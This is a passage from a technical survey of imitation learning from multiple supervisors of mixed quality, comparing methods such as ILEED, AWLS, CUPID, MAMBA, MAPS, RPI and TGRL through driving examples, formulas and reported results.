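ILEED scored higher than ordinary cloning on two robots and lower on two. Both methods ended near or below the weak policy, although an exact clone of the pool would have scored halfway between the two policies. Most of the loss therefore came from failing to reproduce the pool accurately, which better weights might not fix. On the swimmer, the best version saved during training scored 329 with ordinary cloning and 345 with ILEED, so when training stopped mattered much more than which method was used. But the researchers picked those versions by their true scores, which an engineer with only a fixed dataset would not have.

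The paper's own method, LEOS-IL, scored much higher than the two cloning methods, including 6,085 on the ant, but it also practises in the simulator, so data selection alone does not explain the gap. Generative adversarial imitation learning also practises, so comparing its scores with and without data selection is fairer. It scored 1,387 on the ant when it learned from all the records and 5,660 when it learned only from the good ones.

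LEOS-IL identifies the good records by training a classifier to predict who supplied each one. A record typical of the good policy is nine times as likely to come from the best demonstrator as from the worst, and the odds are reversed for a record typical of the weak policy. Using these differences, LEOS-IL sorted more than 99.9% of the records correctly before any practice.

LEOS-IL did less well when the good policy supplied only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's records. A good record was then only three times as likely to come from the best demonstrator as from the worst, and a weak record was almost equally likely to come from either. Depending on the robot, 21% to 57% of the records that LEOS-IL marked as good were weak, although practice in the simulator later corrected most of these errors.

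Even perfect sorting doesn't identify which of the two groups is the good one, so LEOS-IL uses an expert's judgements of a few records to do so. Pan and colleagues used five judgements, but one worked about as well. In a real mixture, one judgement might not be enough, because a person could drive better than a program on the open road and worse at the edge of the lane.

### Weights from measured success

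If the recordings show when each task succeeded, a weight can depend on results instead of resemblance. Tang, He and colleagues (2026), in *AWLS*, train a critic on the demonstrations to estimate an action's *advantage*, which is how much better its prospects are than is usual from that state. They rescale the advantages in each training batch to a value Â between 0 and 1, then set

$$w=e^{3\hat A}$$

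The weights therefore run from 1 to about 20. The limit matters because uneven weights reduce the effective number of records, commonly measured as (Σw)²/Σw². If a tenth of 1,000 records have a weight of 20 and the rest a weight of 1, the set is equivalent to only about 206 equally weighted records.

AWLS applies these weights after ordinary cloning and keeps the cloned policy's parameters fixed. The policy turns random noise and an observation into a short sequence of actions. A small added network learns to adjust the noise so that the policy produces the more heavily weighted actions.

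On four simulated tasks with a robot hand, Tang and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations constant and replaced a growing share with noisy ones. Both kinds came from the same learned policy, whose success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 20% when noise was added. Every method they tested got worse as the noisy share grew, but AWLS still outperformed the others.

The critic's weights may explain why AWLS could not prevent the decline. When half of the demonstrations were noisy, clean actions had on average 2.25 times the weight of noisy ones, or about 69% of the total. If the ratio stayed the same with 80% noisy demonstrations, clean actions would have only 36% of the total weight.

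A further experiment, with clean demonstrations only, separated the effect of the weights from that of the extra training:

| Training after ordinary cloning | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Equal weights | 55.9% |
| AWLS weights shuffled between records | 55.3% |
| Equal weights, best half of demonstrations only | 60.2% |
| AWLS weights | 62.2% |

Extra training had almost no effect unless the weights matched the right actions. The control is well designed, but each figure comes from only 240 attempts, so part of the gap could be due to chance.

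Tang and colleagues also tested AWLS on real robots using only human demonstrations. It completed 65 of 100 attempts across five tasks, compared with 45 for ordinary cloning. For one of these tasks, they examined every step of 70 successful demonstrations and marked the flaws. The critic placed 71% of the steps marked as hesitations, 64% of those marked as detours and 51% of those marked as jerky movements in the lower-advantage half of their demonstration. A critic that could not detect a flaw would place about half of the marked steps there.

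This pattern follows from the reward, which loses 1% of its value with each step of delay. The critic can therefore give lower values to actions that waste time, but a jerky movement that causes no delay would do little to lower its estimates. A slow, careful supervisor would also get less weight than a hasty one if both always succeeded.

### Tracing the clone's results to its demonstrations

A demonstration's success can poorly predict its effect on a clone, as the shortest-path searches showed. In the game with four doors, the program's choices always earned more than the person's code, so a critic that lacked the program's information would rate opening an uncoded door as the best action. If the program's records had 20 times the weight of the person's, an exact clone would open a random uncoded door 95% of the time and average −0.59, compared with 0.17 for equal weights.

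CUPID, which Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes, starts instead from the trained policy's own successes and failures. It traces them back to particular demonstrations using *influence functions*, which estimate how a result would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the network. In general form, the influence of demonstration j on the expected return J is

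$$I_j=-\nabla_\theta J^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell_j$$

where ℓ<sub>j</sub> is the demonstration's cloning loss and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The calculation has two parts:

1. Giving the demonstration more weight would move the network's parameters in the direction −H<sup>−1</sup>∇ℓ<sub>j</sub>.
2. The gradient ∇J gives the effect of that movement on the return. An engineer can estimate it by running the policy and comparing the actions it took in successful and failed attempts.

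A demonstration with positive influence should count more, and one with negative influence should count less or be removed. In the door game, the clone would lose points whenever it picked a bad door, so the program's demonstrations would have negative influence even though they all succeed.

Agia applied CUPID to mixed-quality demonstrations, to finding robust strategies, and to isolating misleading correlations in the data. The most robust strategy may not be the one that looks most polished. A clumsy grasp that tolerates errors could train a more reliable policy than a neat grasp that needs great precision, which might suit a skilled operator but fail whenever a clone is slightly inaccurate.

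However, influence estimates only the effect of a small change in a demonstration's weight on one trained network. Removing many demonstrations at once may have a different effect. Estimating influence also requires trial runs of the policy, which a team working only from recordings may be unable to carry out safely.

### The labels each method needs

None of these methods can judge quality from unlabelled states and actions alone. Each needs some additional information and can fail in its own way:

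| Method | Extra information | A likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Constant per supervisor | Who gave each demonstration, and test results for choosing the constants | The better supervisor changes from state to state |
| DWBC, ISW-BC | A small trusted set | Good actions look unlike the expert's |
| ILMAR | A small trusted set | The ranker misjudges states the expert never visited |
| ILEED | Who gave each demonstration | A supervisor makes the same mistake consistently |
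| LEOS-IL | Who gave each demonstration, at least one expert judgement, and practice in the environment | The demonstrators are nearly equal in skill |
| AWLS | When each recorded task succeeded | A supervisor used facts the clone lacks |
| CUPID | Successes and failures of the trained policy | There are too few trial runs to estimate influence |

The states in which an engineer collects these labels may matter as much as the number of labels. For example, a hundred trusted drives down the middle of the lane contain little information about which of the program's recoveries are good. If an expert can judge only a few dozen actions, the best choices are probably those where the recorded supervisors disagree and a mistake would be serious. In states where all the recorded actions are bad, even perfect labels would give the clone no good action to copy.

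## Choosing between supervisors state by state

An engineer who can run the car and score the results can use trials, instead of relying on recordings, to find out which supervisor does better in each situation. This can matter even when the supervisors' overall scores are identical.

Suppose a drive succeeds only if the car gets through a busy junction and then a narrow bridge. The person is good at junctions and poor on bridges, and the steering program is the reverse.

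| Who drives | Junction | Bridge | Whole drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Program | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Exact clone of an equal mixture | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Person at the junction, program on the bridge | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The clone scores 0.45, the average of its supervisors' scores. An exact clone must score this average, so giving each supervisor a constant weight would not help. The person reaches the bridge in 90% of drives and the program in 50%, so the clone copies the person on the bridge 64% of the time, even though the person drives worse there than the program.

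### Following the supervisor with the highest value

A supervisor's *value function*, V<sup>k</sup>(s), is the expected return from state s if supervisor k acts from there until the end of the episode. On the bridge, the program's value is 0.9 and the person's is 0.5. The *max-following* policy obeys whichever supervisor has the highest value in the current state:

$$\pi^{\bullet}(a\mid s)=\pi^{k_s}(a\mid s),\qquad k_s=\arg\max_k V^k(s)$$

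Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, prove that from every state, this policy does at least as well as the best single supervisor. That is, its value in state s is at least f(s), the highest of the supervisors' values in that state.

1. In state s, the policy takes the action of a supervisor whose value is f(s). If that supervisor kept control, the expected return would be f(s).
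2. In the next state, the policy may switch, but only to a supervisor whose value there is at least as high. The switch cannot lower the expected return.
3. The same argument applies at every later step.

This guarantee does not ensure a value of 0.81. Both supervisors have a value of 0.45 at the start of the junction, because each value assumes that the same driver will also cross the bridge. Max-following could break the tie in favour of the program, which would leave its own value at 0.45.

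Max-following does little better if the junction takes several decisions. Suppose the junction consists of ten equally risky steps. After one step, the program's value is 0.48 and the person's is 0.45, because less of the junction remains. Max-following therefore gives the program control for the rest of the junction and succeeds about 48% of the time at best.

Looking one action ahead solves this problem. If r(s,a) is the immediate reward and s′ the next state, the improved policy takes the action

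$$a_s=\arg\max_a\;\bigl\{r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[f(s')]\bigr\}$$

At each step of the junction, the person's action is more likely than the program's to get the car safely to the next step, and f has the same value there whoever was steering. The policy therefore copies the person until the bridge and the program after that, and succeeds 81% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues call this rule *max-aggregation*. It also does at least as well as each supervisor alone, and it can improve on a supervisor who is best in every state, whereas max-following would only copy that supervisor. But Cheng and colleagues give an example in which max-following does better. Max-aggregation looks one action ahead but scores each action as if a single supervisor will then finish the episode, so the wrong action can score highest.

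Both rules also need accurate values. Hussing, Kearns and colleagues (2024), in *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles*, construct a small task in which max-following earns nearly one point per step with exact values, but a tiny value error at the starting state can send it the wrong way, after which it earns nothing.

### LOLS: who should finish the episode?

Supervisors' values are usually unknown, so a learning algorithm must estimate them from trials. In a trial, a *roll-in* policy acts up to some moment, and a *roll-out* policy finishes the episode. Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) tested different choices for both in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*. They used one supervisor at a time, which they call the reference policy.

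One of their tasks was dependency parsing, in which a program reads a sentence and decides which word each word depends on. In "red car", for example, "red" depends on "car". Their algorithm, LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), trains a parser as follows:

1. The learner parses a sentence up to some point.
2. The algorithm tries every action available there.
3. After each action, either the reference policy or the learner finishes the sentence. The algorithm picks between them at random, with equal probability in the experiments.
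4. An action's cost is how much worse the final result was than after the best action. The learner trains to choose actions with low costs.

Chang and colleagues used three hand-written reference policies. One was optimal, one made the right choice when it was obvious and an arbitrary one otherwise, and one always chose arbitrarily. These are the percentages of words that the trained parsers attached correctly when the learner did the roll-in:

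| Reference policy | Reference finishes | Random choice (LOLS) | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

When a bad policy finishes the sentence, its later mistakes make a good action now look less useful than it is. In driving, a perfect line through the junction looks hardly better than a poor one if whoever takes over usually crashes on the bridge. Letting the learner finish some trials shows how much the action is worth to the learner. When the bad reference policy did the roll-in, no method of finishing got above 68.7%, because the learner had too little practice in the states its own actions led to.

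In classifying network intrusions, the choice of roll-out policy made no measurable difference as long as the learner did the roll-in, even with a bad reference policy. In tagging words as nouns, verbs and so on, the random choice lowered accuracy from 95.6% to 94.1%, but the reference policy was optimal, so departing from it could not help.

Chang and colleagues prove that, given a good enough underlying learner, LOLS produces a policy that either substantially outperforms the reference or performs about as well as it and is close to *locally optimal*, meaning that no change to a single decision would improve it much. In the worst case, though, the number of updates needed to reach a local optimum grows exponentially with episode length. LOLS also has to return to the same state to try each action, which is easy with a half-finished sentence but hard with a car on a road.

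### MAMBA: learning from several supervisors

Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, MAMBA, combines roll-outs with max-aggregation. Each round has five steps:

1. The algorithm picks a supervisor and a switching time at random.
2. The learner acts until that time, and the supervisor finishes the episode.
3. The rewards from the supervisor's part improve the estimate of that supervisor's value function.
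4. The learner completes new episodes by itself.
5. The algorithm makes the learner's actions more likely if they did better than expected, and less likely if they did worse. The expectation comes from f̂, the highest of the estimated values.

In its simplest form, the last step scores an action by its advantage over f̂:

$$\hat A(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[\hat f(s')]-\hat f(s)$$

MAMBA needs the states and rewards from the supervisor's part of the episode, but not the supervisor's actions. After N rounds, the expected return of the best policy it has produced is at least

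$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_k V^k(s_0)\bigr]+\Delta-\epsilon-O\!\left(b+\sqrt{v/N}\right)$$

Here s<sub>0</sub> is the starting state and Δ, which is never negative, is the gain from looking one action ahead. The term ε is the loss if the learner's network cannot represent the improved policy, and b and v are the bias and variance of the updates. In the driving example, the first term is only 0.45, and Δ adds the other 0.36. More rounds reduce the effect of variance but not of bias, so the guarantee stays weak if the estimated values are consistently wrong.

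MAMBA's setting λ determines how far ahead it looks. It looks one action ahead at λ = 0 and becomes ordinary reinforcement learning at λ = 1. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with one weak supervisor, λ = 0 learned faster than ordinary reinforcement learning but levelled off below the best possible score. A setting of 0.9 worked best, and Cheng and colleagues used it for the tests with several supervisors, so reinforcement learning contributed substantially to those results, as did the supervisors.

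In four simulated control tasks, MAMBA outperformed both reinforcement learning and a method that imitated only the best supervisor. Adding weaker supervisors to the best one could improve the results, but this benefit shrank on the more complex machines. Cheng and colleagues point out that each extra supervisor adds a value function to estimate from the same number of trials. They mention human drivers and hand-written controllers as possible supervisors, but every supervisor in the experiments was a partly trained neural network.

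### MAPS: choosing which supervisor to query

Picking supervisors at random wastes trials on those that have already done badly. Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles*, introduced MAPS, which queries the supervisor with the highest value of

$$\hat V^k(s)+\sqrt{\frac{2H^2\log(2/\delta)}{N_k(s)}}$$

where H is the highest possible return, N<sub>k</sub>(s) is the number of times supervisor k has taken over in state s, and δ is a small allowed probability of error. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. MAPS therefore tries a supervisor if it seems good or has had few trials. If states never repeat exactly, MAPS trains several value networks and uses the disagreement between their estimates as the bonus.

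Let K be the number of supervisors and D<sub>i</sub> the amount by which supervisor i falls short of the best one in a given state. Up to constants, the numbers of trials that are enough to identify the best supervisor there are

$$\text{random choice: }K\sum_i\frac{H^2}{D_i^2}\log\frac{K}{\delta}\qquad\qquad\text{MAPS: }K+\sum_i\frac{H^2}{D_i^2}\log\frac{K}{\delta}$$

MAPS can thus reduce the number of trials by roughly a factor of K, which is only about two when the supervisors are one person and one program. Telling similar supervisors apart still takes many trials. A supervisor that falls short by 10% of the highest possible return adds 100 to the sum before the logarithm, and one that falls short by 5% adds 400. In practice, a value network can share information between similar states, so it doesn't need that many trials in each.

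MAPS outperformed MAMBA, reinforcement learning and the best supervisor on three of four simulated control tasks. On a running task, MAPS soon queried the best supervisor most often, while MAMBA continued to query all three supervisors about equally. The exception was a walking task, where Liu and colleagues suspect that the supervisors were already good and that MAPS had too little stored data to estimate their values accurately early in training.

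A variant, MAPS-SE, also chooses when the supervisor takes over. The learner keeps control until it reaches a state where the estimated value of the most promising supervisor is uncertain. This improved results on the running task, but the uncertainty threshold needed careful tuning. Hussing and colleagues later tried MAPS with highly skilled supervisors on simulated robot-arm tasks, and it learned almost nothing even after they tuned it.

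### When the learner overtakes its supervisors

Imitating its supervisors holds a learner back once it has become better than them. Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* with RPI, which adds the learner to the set of supervisors.

To choose who will finish an episode, RPI compares an optimistic estimate of each supervisor's value with a cautious estimate of the learner's. Suppose a supervisor's estimated value is 0.60 ± 0.10 and the learner's is 0.70 ± 0.15. The supervisor finishes, because its optimistic estimate is 0.70 and the learner's cautious estimate is only 0.55. If the learner's estimate later becomes 0.80 ± 0.05, its cautious estimate rises to 0.75, and the learner finishes.

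The baseline for judging the learner's actions also includes the learner's own value. If the highest estimate is too uncertain, RPI ignores it and uses the learner's value instead. Training therefore starts as imitation and turns into ordinary reinforcement learning, and the change can happen earlier in some states than others.

RPI outperformed MAMBA, MAPS, reinforcement learning and two other methods on all eight simulated tasks. When swinging up a pole on a cart, it scored 645 with three supervisors but less than 600 with any one of them. This is fairly direct evidence that the learner combined different strengths, although the supervisors were again learned policies.

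A supervisor with privileged information causes a different problem. In the game with four doors, the program always earns 2 points and the person earns 1 by entering a code. Suppose the code has several digits and a wrong digit carries no penalty. At the last digit, the correct key ends the game with 1 point, while a wrong key lets the game continue, and the program's value there is still 2. A learner that looks one action ahead will choose a wrong key every time, because it values the next state as if the program could take over there.

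In *TGRL*, Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023) judge the supervisor, which they call the teacher, by its effect on the learner's score. They train one policy on both rewards and imitation, and another on rewards alone. The algorithm gives imitation more weight when the first policy earns more reward than the second, and less weight when it earns less.

One test, Tiger Door, is a maze in which a goal and a trap swap places at random. The teacher sees which is which and walks straight to the goal. The student cannot tell them apart unless it first touches a button, which the teacher never does. A student that purely imitates the teacher reaches the goal only half the time.

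| Teacher's success rate | Student on Tiger Door | Student on Lava Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 100% | 97% |
| 40% | 100% | 65% |

Lava Crossing is harder, and reinforcement learning alone never succeeded there. The student trained with the 40% teacher still did better than its teacher, but learning from rewards gave it less success to build on. In another task, a simulated hand had to turn a pen using touch alone. TGRL succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 54% for imitation and 47% for reinforcement learning. A teacher that received the pen's exact position succeeded 78% of the time.

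TGRL uses the same imitation weight in every state. ADVISOR adjusts the weight state by state, but it did no better than pure imitation on Tiger Door. The student can copy the teacher as far as the final fork, so ADVISOR switches to rewards only after the student has passed the path to the button. Shenfeld and colleagues still suggest varying the weight by state to improve TGRL.

The cost of a poor supervisor also depends on how well the learner would do alone. Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor (2016), in *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings*, bound the learner's *regret*, its total shortfall from optimal behaviour. Following a supervisor multiplies the bound by

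$$1-\beta+\rho\beta$$

where β measures the supervisor's influence and ρ is the supervisor's regret divided by the regret of learning alone. With β = 0.5, a supervisor with ρ = 0.4 lowers the bound by 30%, and one with ρ = 2 raises it by 50%. Zhan and colleagues combine several supervisors by majority vote, which cannot settle a disagreement between one person and one program.

### Keeping the supervisors in use

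The car could also keep its supervisors and switch between them while driving, so no single network has to reproduce them all. Hussing and colleagues' algorithm, MaxIteration, learns the supervisors' values for the first step of an episode and uses them to choose which supervisor acts. It then acts on that choice to reach the states where the second step begins, learns the values there, and repeats this for each later step. This reduces the problem to predicting each supervisor's return, an ordinary supervised-learning task.

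They tested a simplified version of MaxIteration on a simulated robot arm, using supervisors trained for related tasks. For example, one supervisor had learned to put a box in a bin and the other to push a plate, and the new task was to push the box. MaxIteration always did at least as well as the better supervisor, and it solved some tasks that neither could. On other tasks, the return rose but the arm still failed.

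Mignacco, Jonckheere and Stoltz (2025), in *Online Matching via Reinforcement Learning*, applied switching to hand-written rules for matching problems such as organ exchange, where patients and donors arrive over time. Their method gives each rule a probability q in each state and can update it according to

$$q_t(k\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\Bigl(\eta\sum_{h<t}\hat A_h(s,k)\Bigr)$$

where η sets the speed of learning and Â<sub>h</sub>(s,k) is the estimated advantage of letting rule k act once and then continuing with the mixture used in round h.

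This definition avoids the tie at the junction. If the person and the program start with equal probabilities, their mixture succeeds on the bridge 70% of the time. Choosing the person at the junction is then worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and choosing the program is worth 0.35. As the method learns to use the program on the bridge, the person becomes an even better choice at the junction.

In simulations, including one of organ exchange, the combined policy outperformed each rule alone and learned faster than ordinary reinforcement learning. Each decision still comes from a rule that people can inspect, but the method can only choose actions that at least one of the rules would take. Errors in the advantages also limit the guarantee. If later rewards lose 1% of their value per step, an average error of e can lower the total reward by up to 100e, however long the method runs.

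### Handovers, trials and changed conditions

Estimating values can take more trials than a person could provide. On its two most complex machines, MAMBA ran 256 trials in each training round. If each trial took a minute, a person would have to drive for more than four hours before a single update to the learner.

People also cannot take over safely at arbitrary moments. A driver who suddenly gets the wheel halfway round a bend needs time to take in the situation, so the trial would measure the value of a surprised driver. An engineer could hand over only at safe places, such as the approach to the bridge, but could then directly estimate the person's value only there. The engineer could instead run a clone of the person in unlimited simulated trials, but the clone might drive very differently from the person in unfamiliar states, where the choice of supervisor may matter most.

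Some programs also take a lot of computation to query. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026), a survey, describes a system that used weaker policies to label states where querying the best expert would have taken too much computation. Most of the work the survey covers uses a single expert.

Frequent switching can damage a machine. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) describes a real cart-pole with one controller to swing the pole up and another to balance it. Poorly designed switching can make such a system *chatter*, or alternate rapidly between controllers, which wears out the motor. A switching rule based on a theoretical analysis of the balancing controller proved too strict. The researchers widened the range of states in which that controller could act and set different conditions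 for starting and stopping it, so that it stayed in control for longer. A max-following car might need similar rules when two supervisors' values are nearly equal.

Value estimates can also become wrong when the environment changes. Suppose ice on the bridge cuts the program's success rate there from 90% to 20%, and the person's from 50% to 40%. A car that still relies on the old values gives the program control on the bridge and succeeds on 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of drives. The person alone would succeed on 36%. Hussing and colleagues explicitly assume that the dynamics stay the same when they reuse old supervisors.

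In *Learning When to Switch* (2025), an agent learns when to switch between two fixed strategies in a maze. It starts from scratch in every episode, so it doesn't rely on old values. Learning takes up part of each episode, and the paper proposes saving the values to speed it up. Relearning would be dangerous on an icy bridge, because the car would have to try its driving program again to find out how badly the program now drives.
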